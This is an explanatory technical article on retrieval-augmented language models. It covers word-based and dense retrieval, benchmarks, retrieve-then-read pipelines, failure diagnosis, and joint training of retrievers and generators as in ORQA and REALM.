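# Retrieve-then-read and integrated retrieval and generation in language models

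## What a retrieval-augmented language model is made of

A retrieval-augmented language model draws on text from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, when it produces an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Retrieve-then-read systems, in which one component finds passages relevant to a question and another answers from them, are older than the name. Other designs train the two components together, merge them into one network, or let the model issue its own searches.

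### Knowledge in the weights

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts well across a very large body of text. BART-large, which Lewis and colleagues built on, has 400 million weights, which is small by current standards. Predicting well requires facts as well as grammar, since "The capital of Peru is" is nearly always followed by "Lima". Researchers call the knowledge a model stores in its weights its parametric memory.

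A language model stores a fact such as the currency of Scotland across many weights that also do other work, so nobody can open the model and correct an entry. The obvious way to change a fact is more training, but Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) list three problems with this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*: the developer needs access to the weights, which many commercial models do not expose, the cost grows with the amount of new text, and the extra training degrades abilities the model already had. The answers are also hard to check, because a model that answers "pound sterling" from its weights cannot point to a passage that supports the answer, and a model that lacks the fact will often invent one just as fluently (a hallucination).

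A model can also fail to produce a fact that its weights contain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates encoding, whether the weights contain the fact, from recall, whether the model can produce it when a question calls for it. Recall can depend on the question's phrasing and direction. For example, a model might correctly complete a sentence about Scotland's currency but omit Scotland when asked where people pay in sterling.

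Non-parametric memory is knowledge stored outside the model's weights. In these systems it is ordinary text, which a person can read, correct or delete.

### From the collection to an answer

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) started from a copy of the English Wikipedia dated 20 December 2018. They removed tables, infoboxes, lists and disambiguation pages, then cut the remaining text into 21,015,324 separate blocks of 100 words, each preceded by its article's title. Lewis and colleagues used the same copy, also in 100-word blocks.

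A search returns passages, so the way the text is cut affects what the system can find. Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* that a passage has to be long enough to carry useful context but short enough to match a narrow query. A fixed 100-word block can also end in the middle of a sentence. Wikipedia puts facts such as a country's currency in infoboxes, and once the infoboxes are removed, the system can find those facts only if the running text also states them.

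Software then turns the passages into an index, a stored form that a computer can search quickly. The retriever takes a query, scores the passages in the index against it and returns the best few. Karpukhin and colleagues define it as a function from a query $q$ and a collection $\mathcal{C}$ to a small subset of $k$ passages, with $k$ typically between 20 and 100. Some systems add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the retriever's results. Finally, the reader produces the answer. It can be an extractive reader, which copies a span of words from a passage, or a generator, which writes the answer token by token, as any language model does.

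Lewis and colleagues report their system's output for a real query, "what currency needed in scotland", from MS MARCO, a dataset of search-engine questions. The retriever converts the query into the form the index uses, scores the passages, and returns, say, the top ten. A passage from an article on Scottish banknotes would be useful, while one on medieval Scottish coinage would look relevant but help little. The generator takes the query and the retrieved passages, computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the answer, and repeats until the answer is complete. One version of the system wrote, "The currency needed in Scotland is the pound sterling."

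BART produced nearly the same sentence without any passages to read. A correct answer therefore does not show whether the model used the retrieved passages. Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support the claims in the answer. Reliance is whether the model used a passage to produce the answer. An answer from parametric memory that happens to agree with every retrieved passage is faithful, even though the model did not rely on them.

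### Matching by words: BM25

The older way to score a passage is to count the words it shares with the query. The standard formula is BM25, which grew out of the Okapi search system at City University in London. For a query $q$ and a passage $d$,

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages in the collection, $n_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$, $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the length of the passage, and avgdl is the average passage length. The user tunes the constants $k_1$ and $b$.

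The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 21 million passages, a word that occurs in 21,000 of them has a weight of about 6.9, and a word that occurs in 2.1 million has a weight of about 2.2. In the Scotland query, "scotland" and "currency" would therefore count for much more than "what" or "in". The fraction on the right raises the score when a word is repeated, but each repetition adds less than the one before. In a passage of average length, with $k_1$ at 0.9 (the value Karpukhin and colleagues used), one occurrence of a word contributes 0.53 of its weight, two contribute 0.69 and ten contribute 0.92. The fraction stays below 1 however often the word occurs. The term with $b$ lowers the scores of long passages, which tend to contain more of the query's words simply because they are long.

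BM25 runs on an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word. The software only has to look at the lists for the words in the query, because every other passage scores zero. BM25 therefore misses passages that answer the question without sharing any words with it, such as "Scottish shops take pounds and pence."

### Matching by meaning: two encoders and an inner product

Dense retrieval compares texts using learned vectors instead of shared words. A network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and is trained to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". A word-matching system would have difficulty matching the two, but a good encoder places "bad guy" near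 "villain".

Their retriever uses two encoders, $E_Q$ for questions and $E_P$ for passages, both starting from BERT, a language model that reads text without generating it. Each outputs 768 numbers. The score is the inner product of the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

The system multiplies each of the 768 numbers in the question vector by the number at the same position in the passage vector, then adds up the products. Because the passage vector does not depend on the question, the system can compute all 21 million passage vectors in advance and store them as the index. It then only has to encode each question as it arrives. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, contrast this design, the bi-encoder, with the cross-encoder, a network that takes the question and one passage together and compares them token by token.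 A cross-encoder is more precise, but it has to run again for every question-passage pair, so it is used to rerank a short list of passages.

The encoders have to learn which questions belong with which passages. Training uses context labels, marks that say which passage answers a training question. For one question $q$ with a positive passage $p^+$ and $n$ negative passages $p_1^-,\dots,p_n^-$, the training procedure minimises

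$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

The loss is small when the right passage scores well above the wrong ones. Karpukhin and colleagues get most of their wrong passages by reusing those already in the training batch. They process 128 questions at a time and use each question's positive passage as a negative for the other 127. They also add one harder negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that does not contain the answer, and share these across the batch, so each question has 255 wrong passages.

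For some datasets, the labels come from human annotators who marked the passage. For others, Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer string, and dropped the question if none of the top 100 passages did. These automatic labels can be wrong. For example, if the answer is the currency "pound", a passage about a pound of Scottish butter contains the string but has nothing to do with money.

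### Why the search is approximate

Scoring one question against 21 million passages takes about 16 billion multiplications, and the vectors fill some 65 gigabytes if each number takes four bytes. This is feasible, and *RocketQA* (2020), which describes another two-encoder retriever, uses an exact search over every vector. But the computation grows with the collection and must be repeated for every question, and *The Faiss library* (2024), on a widely used package for vector search, describes the brute-force method as too slow for large datasets. When vectors are short, software can speed up an exact search by skipping whole regions of the space, but with long vectors these methods are no faster than comparing everything.

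Many systems use approximate search. Both Karpukhin and colleagues and Lewis and colleagues use an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) index, a graph in which each vector is linked to nearby vectors. The search starts at one vector and follows links towards higher-scoring ones, so it scores only a small part of the collection. It can therefore miss a passage that an exact search would have returned. For some applications this hardly matters, because small differences in score do not reliably separate relevant items from irrelevant ones.

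### Tasks, scores and datasets

Researchers usually test these systems on open-domain question answering, in which a system answers factual questions on many topics from a large document collection without being told which document contains the answer. In reading comprehension, by contrast, the system gets the right paragraph along with the question. Open-domain question answering goes back to the annual TREC competitions in information retrieval. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch et al., 2017) set up the task with Wikipedia as the only source. Its DrQA system paired a document retriever with a neural reader.

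Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer after light normalisation, typically ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It is easy to compute but strict. If the reference is "pound sterling", the full sentence about Scotland quoted above scores zero, so systems in these tests learn to give short answers.

Exact match is a measure of the whole system. The usual measure for the retriever alone is Recall@k, which has two meanings. In question-answering work, it is mostly the share of questions for which at least one relevant passage is among the top $k$, which some authors call top-k accuracy. In traditional information retrieval, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it is the share of all the relevant passages that appear in the top $k$, averaged over questions. If a question has two relevant passages and the retriever finds one of them in its top five, the question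 scores 1 under the question-answering meaning and 1/2 under the traditional one. Many papers also treat a passage as relevant if it contains the answer string, even if the passage doesn't support the answer.

Four datasets recur in this literature.

- **Natural Questions** consists of real Google queries, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. The open-domain test set has 3,610 questions.
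- **TriviaQA** collects trivia questions and their answers from the web. Karpukhin and colleagues had only question-answer pairs to work with, so their context labels for it are automatic. The test set has 11,313 questions.
- **HotpotQA** requires multi-hop reasoning, which means combining facts from more than one place. "In which city was the writer of the film *Gigli* born?" would be a question of this type, since one passage names the writer and another gives the birthplace. Annotators marked the supporting facts, so a researcher can check the evidence as well as the answer.
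- **PopQA**, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), grades questions by popularity. That lets researchers look separately at obscure facts, which a model's weights are less likely to have captured.

### Three senses of "integrated"

Writers describe a system as integrated when they mean quite different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from this.

The word can refer to training. In joint training, the error in the final answer updates both the retriever and the generator. In separate training, the retriever first learns from context labels, as above, and the reader then learns from passages that the trained retriever returns.

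Integration can also refer to architecture, meaning where the evidence enters the network and whether one network both retrieves and generates. In the most modular designs, the system pastes the passages into the prompt as plain text, which works with any generator that accepts a long enough prompt. Tang and colleagues order the alternatives by depth, with evidence entering through the encoder, through the probabilities the model assigns to the next token, or, at the deepest level, through the weights. A single network can also retrieve or rerank passages as well as generate the text.

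Systems also differ in what controls the search. In a pipeline, the designer decides in advance whether the system searches, with what query and how often, whereas in agentic retrieval the model decides at run time. The number of searches does not distinguish the two, because Tang and colleagues would still class a system as a pipeline if its designer wrote a loop that searches four times for every question.

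A system can be integrated in one of these senses and modular in the others. The RAG model of Lewis and colleagues trains its question encoder jointly with its generator, but its passage encoder stays fixed, its passages enter as text, and it searches once per question. kNN-LM takes an ordinary language model and blends its next-token probabilities with a second set derived from similar stretches of stored text. This places retrieval deep in the architecture, but there is no joint training, and the designer still fixes when the search happens. Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for good outcomes, to teach a model to search in the middle of its reasoning, but the search engine remains a separate component that the training does not change.

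## The case for a separate retriever and reader

By 2017, models could answer a question about a paragraph if they were given the right paragraph. Chen and colleagues combined such a model with a search engine that found the text for it to read. Most later retrieve-then-read systems follow the pattern of their system, DrQA.

### Word search and a span reader

DrQA's retriever uses no machine learning. It represents each of about 5.1 million Wikipedia articles by its words and bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words), gives rare ones more weight using TF-IDF, a relative of BM25, and returns the five articles that best match the question. Bigrams preserve a little word order, so an article about New Hampshire gets credit for the whole name. Chen and colleagues tested the retriever on SQuAD, a dataset of questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs they had read. For 77.8% of the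 questions, at least one of the five articles contained the answer, compared with 62.7% for Wikipedia's own search engine.

The reader is a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time. It scores each token in a paragraph as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then picks the span of at most 16 tokens with the largest product of start and end scores. DrQA compares spans from different paragraphs using unnormalised scores, because if the scores in every paragraph had to sum to one, the least bad span in a paragraph with no answer would still score highly. Chen and colleagues trained the reader on 87,599 SQuAD questions, each with its correct paragraph.

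The reader scored 69.5% exact match when given the right paragraph, 49.4% when given the right article, and 27.1% with all of Wikipedia to search. *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) attributes the drop largely to errors by the TF-IDF retriever. But Chen and colleagues thought the retriever worked relatively well, and pointed to SQuAD's questions, which can be ambiguous without the paragraph.

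The results support Chen and colleagues. About 20 of the 42 points are lost even when the reader is given the correct article. If the retriever fails on 22.2% of questions and the reader gets none of those right, the score should fall from 49.4% to about 38%, a loss of 11 points. The remaining 11 points are probably lost because the reader picks wrong spans from the extra articles, or because some articles contain the answer string without answering the question.

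### A learned search half

Karpukhin and colleagues kept the two-part design but replaced keyword search with Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), a trained retriever with two encoders. Its contrastive loss compares the right passage's score with the scores of wrong passages, so the choice of wrong passages matters a great deal.

Reusing the other questions' passages makes wrong passages almost free. With a batch of $B$ questions, let $\mathbf{Q}$ be the matrix of question vectors and $\mathbf{P}$ the matrix of their right passages' vectors. The product

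$$\mathbf{S}=\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{P}^{\top}$$

is a $B\times B$ table of scores, with the correct pairs on the diagonal and wrong pairs everywhere else. A batch of 128 questions therefore gives 16,384 scored pairs from only 256 runs of the encoders.

Training with seven wrong passages per question, drawn from the whole training set, gave a top-5 accuracy of 42.6% on the Natural Questions development set. Drawing the seven from the same batch gave 51.1%, and using 127 from the batch gave 55.8%. Adding one BM25 passage per question raised accuracy to 65.8%. Training on these harder passages teaches the encoders a distinction they cannot learn from random passages on other topics.

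Some passages used as negatives do answer the question, because annotators mark only one or a few of the 21 million passages as correct. The encoders then learn to place good evidence far from the question. To address this, *RocketQA* filters out hard negatives that probably answer the question. It also enlarges the pool of negatives and adds training data, and it improves on earlier retrievers on MS MARCO and Natural Questions.

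DPR put a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of Natural Questions test questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD (68.8% to 63.2%), where annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passage and tended to reuse its words. BM25 also does better with rare names. For the question "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", BM25 returned a passage naming the actor, while DPR returned one about a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl.

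### Reading many passages at once

DPR's own reader scores each passage, chooses the best one and copies a span from it, so the final answer comes from a single passage. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, replaced it with a generator that draws on all of them, a design they call Fusion-in-Decoder. They used T5, a model with an encoder that turns input text into vectors and a decoder that writes the output. The encoder $E$ processes each passage separately, together with the question and the article's title. The decoder $D$ then attends to all the results at once:

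$$a=D\big([E(\tilde p_1);\dots;E(\tilde p_n)]\big)$$

Here $\tilde p_i$ is the $i$-th passage with its question and title, and the semicolons mean joining end to end.

Encoding passages separately makes it practical to use a large number of them. An encoder's self-attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the input length. One hundred passages of 250 tokens need 625 million comparisons per layer if they are joined into one text, but only 6.25 million if they are encoded separately. The order of the passages also makes no difference to the answer, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out, because the encoder never receives a passage's position in the list. However, two passages cannot interact until the decoder reads them.

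Fusion-in-Decoder's accuracy rose by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA when it read 100 passages instead of 10, whereas most extractive readers perform best with 10 to 20. Retrieval also let a smaller model outperform a much larger one. Fusion-in-Decoder with 770 million weights and only BM25 for retrieval scored 44.1% on Natural Questions, while a T5 model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval scored 36.6%.

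Fusion-in-Decoder still needs training for its task. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, left the language model entirely alone and put the retrieved text in front of its input. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the model predicts each token from the retrieved document and the preceding text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta\big(x_i\mid[\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{C}}(x_{<i});\,x_{<i}]\big)$$

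The retriever $\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{C}}$ searches the collection $\mathcal{C}$ using the preceding text $x_{<i}$, and the weights $\theta$ never change. Ram and colleagues searched every four tokens, used the last 32 tokens as the query, and kept a single document. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. With BM25, a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights reached 21.5 on a set of Wikipedia articles, slightly better than the 22.0 that a model more than twice its size reached without retrieval. LLaMA-33B, the strongest model they tried, benefited much less, improving only from 6.3 to 6.1.

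A separate retriever can supply passages through the prompt even to commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, and this has become the ordinary way to build these systems. With several passages, the simplest approach is to paste them all into one prompt, where any token can attend to the ones before it. *RA-DIT* (2023) saves prompt space by running the model once per passage and averaging the predictions, weighted by each passage's retrieval score. This suits questions that one passage can answer, but not those whose answer is split between passages, because no single run includes both parts.

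### What the separation buys

The strongest argument for the pipeline is that a team can work on each half without changing the other. The retriever learns from context labels and the reader from answers. The retriever doesn't need many labels. DPR beat BM25 after training on only 1,000 questions, and replacing the annotators' labels with automatic ones lowered its retrieval accuracy by about one point. A developer can also update the system's knowledge by replacing the index.

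Four exact-match scores on Natural Questions, from Karpukhin and colleagues and from Izacard and Grave, show the effect of replacing one part at a time.

| Reader | With BM25 | With DPR |
|---|---|---|
| BERT span reader | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, large | 44.1 | 51.4 |

A better retriever adds 8.9 points with one reader and 7.3 with the other, and a better reader adds 11.5 points with one retriever and 9.9 with the other. Most of each gain therefore remains whichever version of the other component is used. Some of the reader's gain comes from size, since the larger generator has about seven times as many weights as BERT, and the smaller Fusion-in-Decoder scored 48.2 with DPR. The retriever was also not strictly replaced alone, because Karpukhin and colleagues trained a new reader on the output of each retriever they tested.

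The parts can also be reused separately. FEVER is a task in which systems check claims against Wikipedia, and *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) notes that most work on it used DrQA's retriever without its reader.

### The arithmetic of two stages

Let $R$ be the chance that the retriever finds a useful passage, $a$ the reader's accuracy when it does, and $b$ the accuracy when it does not. Either the passage is there or it isn't, so

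$$\text{accuracy}=R\cdot a+(1-R)\cdot b$$

With $R=0.8$, $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$, accuracy is $0.48+0.02=0.50$.

| Change | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $R$ to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Raise $a$ to 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Raise $b$ to 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Perfect retriever, $R=1$ | 1 × 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Perfect reader, $a=1$ | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.82 |

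Accuracy rises at a rate of $a-b$, here 0.5, as $R$ improves, and at a rate of $R$, here 0.8, as $a$ improves. Improving the reader should therefore come first in this system. If the retriever found a useful passage only 40% of the time, the rates would be 0.5 and 0.4, and improving the retriever should come first.

When $b$ is high, retrieval has little left to add. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 combinations of models, retrievers and prompts on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. A medical language model scored 55.5% without retrieval and 60.5% with the best pipeline. The same model reached 59.7% without retrieval when prompted to reason step by step, though this took more than 30 times as long as answering directly.

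The formula treats $R$ and $a$ as independent, but they aren't quite. With the BERT reader, replacing BM25 with DPR raised top-100 accuracy from 73.7% to 85.4% and exact match from 32.6% to 41.5%. If $a$ and $b$ had stayed the same, the two equations would give a $b$ of about −0.23, which is impossible. DPR must have improved the reader's accuracy on the passages it found as well as finding more of them, perhaps by placing several good passages near the top.

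Passing more passages to the reader raises $R$ but can also lower $a$, because the reader has more irrelevant text to get through. In the example, if going from 10 passages to 50 raised $R$ from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowered $a$ from 0.6 to 0.54, the drop in $a$ would cancel nearly all of the gain. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that retrieval quality and answer quality do not reliably rise together.

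### Finding the part at fault

A pipeline records the passages it retrieves, so when an answer is wrong, a developer can check whether those passages contained the evidence. *Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. It runs a pipeline on a fixed set of questions for which the answer-bearing text, or "gold spans", is already known. It records a retrieval failure if the gold spans are missing from the retrieved passages, and a generation failure if they are present but the answer is still wrong. One language model summarises the failures, and another uses the summary and a table of model rankings and prices to choose the next configuration to try.

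After 30 trials this found better pipelines than random search or Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical search method. On HotpotQA, a language-model judge accepted 82.5% of the answers, against 78.6% for the strongest statistical baseline. Most of that gain doesn't come from the diagnosis, since a version without the failure summaries and the ranking table got 81.9%. The gap between the two versions was 3.2 points on MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop dataset, and 1 point on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. The experiment does not separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the ranking table.

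Other work suggests that this kind of diagnosis is usually right in simple cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule, which attributes a wrong answer to retrieval if the retrieved text lacks the needed information, and to generation if the text has the information but does not support the answer. If neither problem is found, a person checks the reference answer. Applied to 600 simulated wrong answers with planted causes, the rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undecided, and matched the planted cause 91% of the time. In live use, a judge model has to estimate whether the text has the needed information and whether it supports the answer, so the judge's mistakes can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A system can also retrieve the right text and then cut it to fit the prompt, which the *Systems-Level Analysis* counts separately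 as a packing failure.

Even when errors are correctly attributed to the retriever or the reader, the error rates can overstate how much fixing one of them would help. In the worked example, 50% of answers are wrong, 18% where the retriever missed and 32% where the reader failed with a useful passage. Fixing retrieval completely would raise accuracy by only 10 percentage points, not 18, because the reader would still answer 40% of the questions the retriever had missed incorrectly.

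Failures are harder to trace to their source in longer pipelines. *Configuring RAG Systems* (2026), a study of 654 configuration problems in ten real systems, found that a problem may show up at a different stage from the one that caused it. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted errors at known steps of a system that searches several times, let it continue, and tested whether diagnostic methods could identify the faulty step. A method based on whether the evidence was covered scored 0.91 for errors at the first step but 0.00 at the second and third, because it picked the first step in 96% of failures. The two kinds of failure can be cleanly separated only in systems that search once.

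### Parts that depend on each other

The parts of a retrieve-then-read system are not fully independent. When Strand and colleagues combined the best retriever, reranker and generator from public rankings, the result scored below random search on all three benchmarks (70.2% against 77.4% on HotpotQA). Interactions between the parts need not be the whole explanation, because random search had 30 attempts to find a good configuration and general rankings may transfer poorly to these tasks. But some interactions are easy to see, such as that small passages hold less text, so a system that uses them has to retrieve more of them.

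Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025), in *RAGSmith*, argue on these grounds that developers should search over whole pipelines. Their genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the better configurations, tested about 100 of 46,080 possibilities in each of six subject areas. The pipelines it found beat a basic one by a modest 3.8% on average, on a score that mixes retrieval and answer quality. This method keeps the parts separate, since the algorithm chooses among existing components and trains none of them.

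Keeping the retriever and generator separate also lets a system choose a different combination for each question. In *One Size Does Not Fit All!*, Anand, Santra and colleagues (2026) paired four retrievers, from word search to a system that splits the question and reranks the results, with three levels of reasoning effort in the generator. They then used the known answers to find the cheapest pair that answered each HotpotQA question correctly. About a quarter of the questions needed no more than the medium setting for either part. Every pair correctly answered "Alfie Allen played Theon Greyjoy on which show?" But more expensive settings sometimes did worse. Only the plain dense retriever led to a correct answer about the nationality of the actress who played Belle Gold, while the more expensive retrievers missed the evidence or brought in distracting text.

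A deployed system doesn't have the answers in advance, so Anand and colleagues built two methods that estimate the right pair from the question. One method needs no training and matched strong fixed pipelines while running much faster. The other fine-tunes a language model to choose the pair, and it gave better answers than the fixed pipelines. Overall, stronger retrieval helped more than extra reasoning effort.

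### Readers trained on clean passages

A deeper criticism of the pipeline is that its two halves are trained for different goals. The retriever is trained to find relevant passages, but the generator can't necessarily use a passage just because it is relevant. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking the Reranker* that generators are often trained on carefully chosen evidence but then given noisy search results in use.

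Older work provides good evidence for the second point. DrQA's reader trained only on correct paragraphs, and its score fell to 27.1% on all of Wikipedia. In Izacard and Grave's tests, a generator trained with 5 passages per question scored 37.8% when reading 100, while one trained with 100 scored 46.5%. However, only 1,000 more training steps with 100 passages raised the first generator's score to 45.0%.

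The mismatch is a training problem, and developers can fix it without merging the retriever and reader. Karpukhin and colleagues did a version of this in 2020, when they trained their reader on one right and 23 wrong passages sampled from the retriever's own top 100. Sun and colleagues go further by adding a selector, a model that picks a subset of the retrieved documents, and training in two alternating stages.

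In the first stage the generator stays fixed. The selector proposes sets of documents, and the generator answers several times from each set, which gives an estimate $\hat p$ of how often it succeeds. The selector's main reward is

$$\min\left(\frac{\hat p}{c},\,\frac{1-\hat p}{1-c}\right)$$

With the target $c$ at 0.5, the reward peaks when the generator succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The selector learns to find evidence that is sufficient but not easy to use. In the second stage, the selector stays fixed and the generator trains on the sets it picks, with rewards for correct answers and for citing a sensible number of documents. After training, Sun and colleagues discard the selector, and the generator reads the top results of an ordinary retriever.

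With Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, average exact match over seven datasets was 26.9% for a plain pipeline and 28.0% with a reranker. Fine-tuning the generator on the top five retrieved passages gave 31.8%, and the full method gave 39.1%. In an ablation on three of the datasets, training the generator helped more than training the selector. The full method averaged 44.2%, which fell to 36.8% without the generator's training and to 42.2% without the selector's. On HotpotQA, the version without a trained selector scored higher than the full method, 41.9% against 38.8%.

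Most of the benefit comes from training the generator on passages that a retriever actually returns. The selector's extra two points are less certain, and the selector weakens the separation somewhat because it learns from the generator's successes and failures. The retriever never changes.

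## The case for training the retriever and the generator together

Sun and colleagues trained the generator on the passages its retriever returned but kept the retriever fixed. Joint training updates the retriever too, using the error in the final answer. It needs only questions and answers, so nobody has to mark which passage answers which question. It also trains the retriever to find passages that help the generator, whereas context labels train it to find passages chosen by an annotator or a string match.

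Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) described ORQA, the first system to learn retrieval this way, in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They argued that a word-search engine, which cannot learn from the task, limits the whole pipeline because the reader never sees a passage the engine missed. They also argued that answering questions differs from ordinary search because people who ask a question lack the information they want, so their wording may have little in common with the passage that contains it.

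### The passage as a hidden variable

A training example consists of a question $x$ and an answer $y$, with no record of the passage $z$ that connects them. Joint training treats $z$ as a latent variable, one that affects the outcome but that nobody observes, and adds up the probability of the answer over every passage it might have been:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability the retriever gives to a passage, and $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability the generator gives to the right answer after reading it. The retriever's probabilities come from its scores $f(x,z)$, the inner products of question and passage vectors:

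$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x,z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{f(x,z')}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to raise $\log p(y\mid x)$. Both factors in the sum are differentiable with respect to the weights, so the gradient of this one objective can update both the retriever and the generator.

ORQA searches 13 million passages, and its reader cannot read them all for every training question. The usual solution is to keep only the $k$ passages with the highest scores, and ORQA keeps five. This is a reasonable approximation if nearly all the other passages have a probability close to zero. The search also stays simple, because ranking passages by probability gives the same order as ranking them by score, which an ordinary vector index can do.

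ORQA's reader copies a span from a passage, and training gives credit to every span that matches the answer string, even when the match is accidental. For the question "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?", one passage explains that the state has seven congressional districts. Another mentions that Alabama is one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. Both contain "seven", so both get credit. Lee and colleagues relied on a good starting point for the retriever to keep passages like the second out of the top five.

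### How an answer updates the retriever

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) worked out in *REALM* what this training does to each passage's score. The probabilities must sum to one, so raising the score of one passage increases its probability and takes a little from all the others. The effect on the probability of the answer is

$$\frac{\partial\, p(y\mid x)}{\partial f(x,z)}=p(z\mid x)\,\big[p(y\mid x,z)-p(y\mid x)\big]$$

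Training maximises the logarithm, so we divide by $p(y\mid x)$. This gives the update weight for each passage:

$$r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x)$$

A passage's weight is positive when the generator does better with that passage than it does on average, and negative when it does worse. Suppose the retriever returns two passages, A and B, and prefers A, but the generator is more likely to produce the right answer from B. Then B gets a positive weight and A gets a negative one.

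| Passage | Retriever's probability | Probability of the right answer | Product | Update weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | (0.2/0.4 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.30 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | (0.7/0.4 − 1) × 0.4 = +0.30 |

The products add up to $p(y\mid x)=0.40$. Training lowers A's score and raises B's by the same amount, even though no one labeled which passage was right.

The update weight is also the change in a passage's probability of being the right one once we know the answer. B supplies 0.28 of the total 0.40, so its probability rises from 0.40 (the prior, assigned by the retriever) to 0.70 (the posterior), and its weight is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The priors and the posteriors each sum to one across the passages, so the weights sum to zero.

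Guu and colleagues show that learning from context labels is a special case of joint training. If one passage makes the right answer certain and every other passage makes it impossible, the retriever gets the same update as it would from a label on that passage. Otherwise, joint training spreads the credit over several passages according to how much each one helped.

A weakness of the formula is that a useful passage gains very little if the retriever ranks it low, because the retriever's own probability is a factor in the weight. If B had started at 0.01 instead of 0.4, with the answer probabilities unchanged, its weight would be only about +0.02. A passage outside the top $k$ gets no weight, so it can rise only as a side effect of changes to the encoders.

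### Starting from a retriever that works a little

This creates a cold-start problem. A retriever with poor vectors returns passages unrelated to the question, so the generator learns to ignore them. Once it does, $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the same for every passage, so every update weight is zero and the retriever cannot improve.

Lee and colleagues solved this by pretraining the retriever without labels on the Inverse Cloze Task. They remove a sentence from a passage and train the retriever to pick the original passage out of a batch of 4,096. One example is the sentence "They are generally slower than horses, but their great stamina helps them outrun predators," taken from a passage about zebras' gaits and how they zigzag when chased. The sentence never mentions zebras, so the retriever has to learn more than word matching.

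Word matching is still useful, so Lee and colleagues left the sentence in the passage in 10% of cases. ORQA scored almost 10 points lower on the Natural Questions development set when they always removed it, and 6 points lower when they never did. They discarded fewer than 10% of training questions with the warm start, but expected to discard almost all of them without it because no retrieved passage would contain the answer.

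ORQA scored 33.3% exact match on Natural Questions, against 26.5% for BM25 with the same kind of reader. On SQuAD it scored 20.2%, against 33.2% for BM25. SQuAD's questions reuse the words of their passages, and ORQA compresses each passage into only 128 numbers. So learning to retrieve helped on questions that people asked because they wanted the answers.

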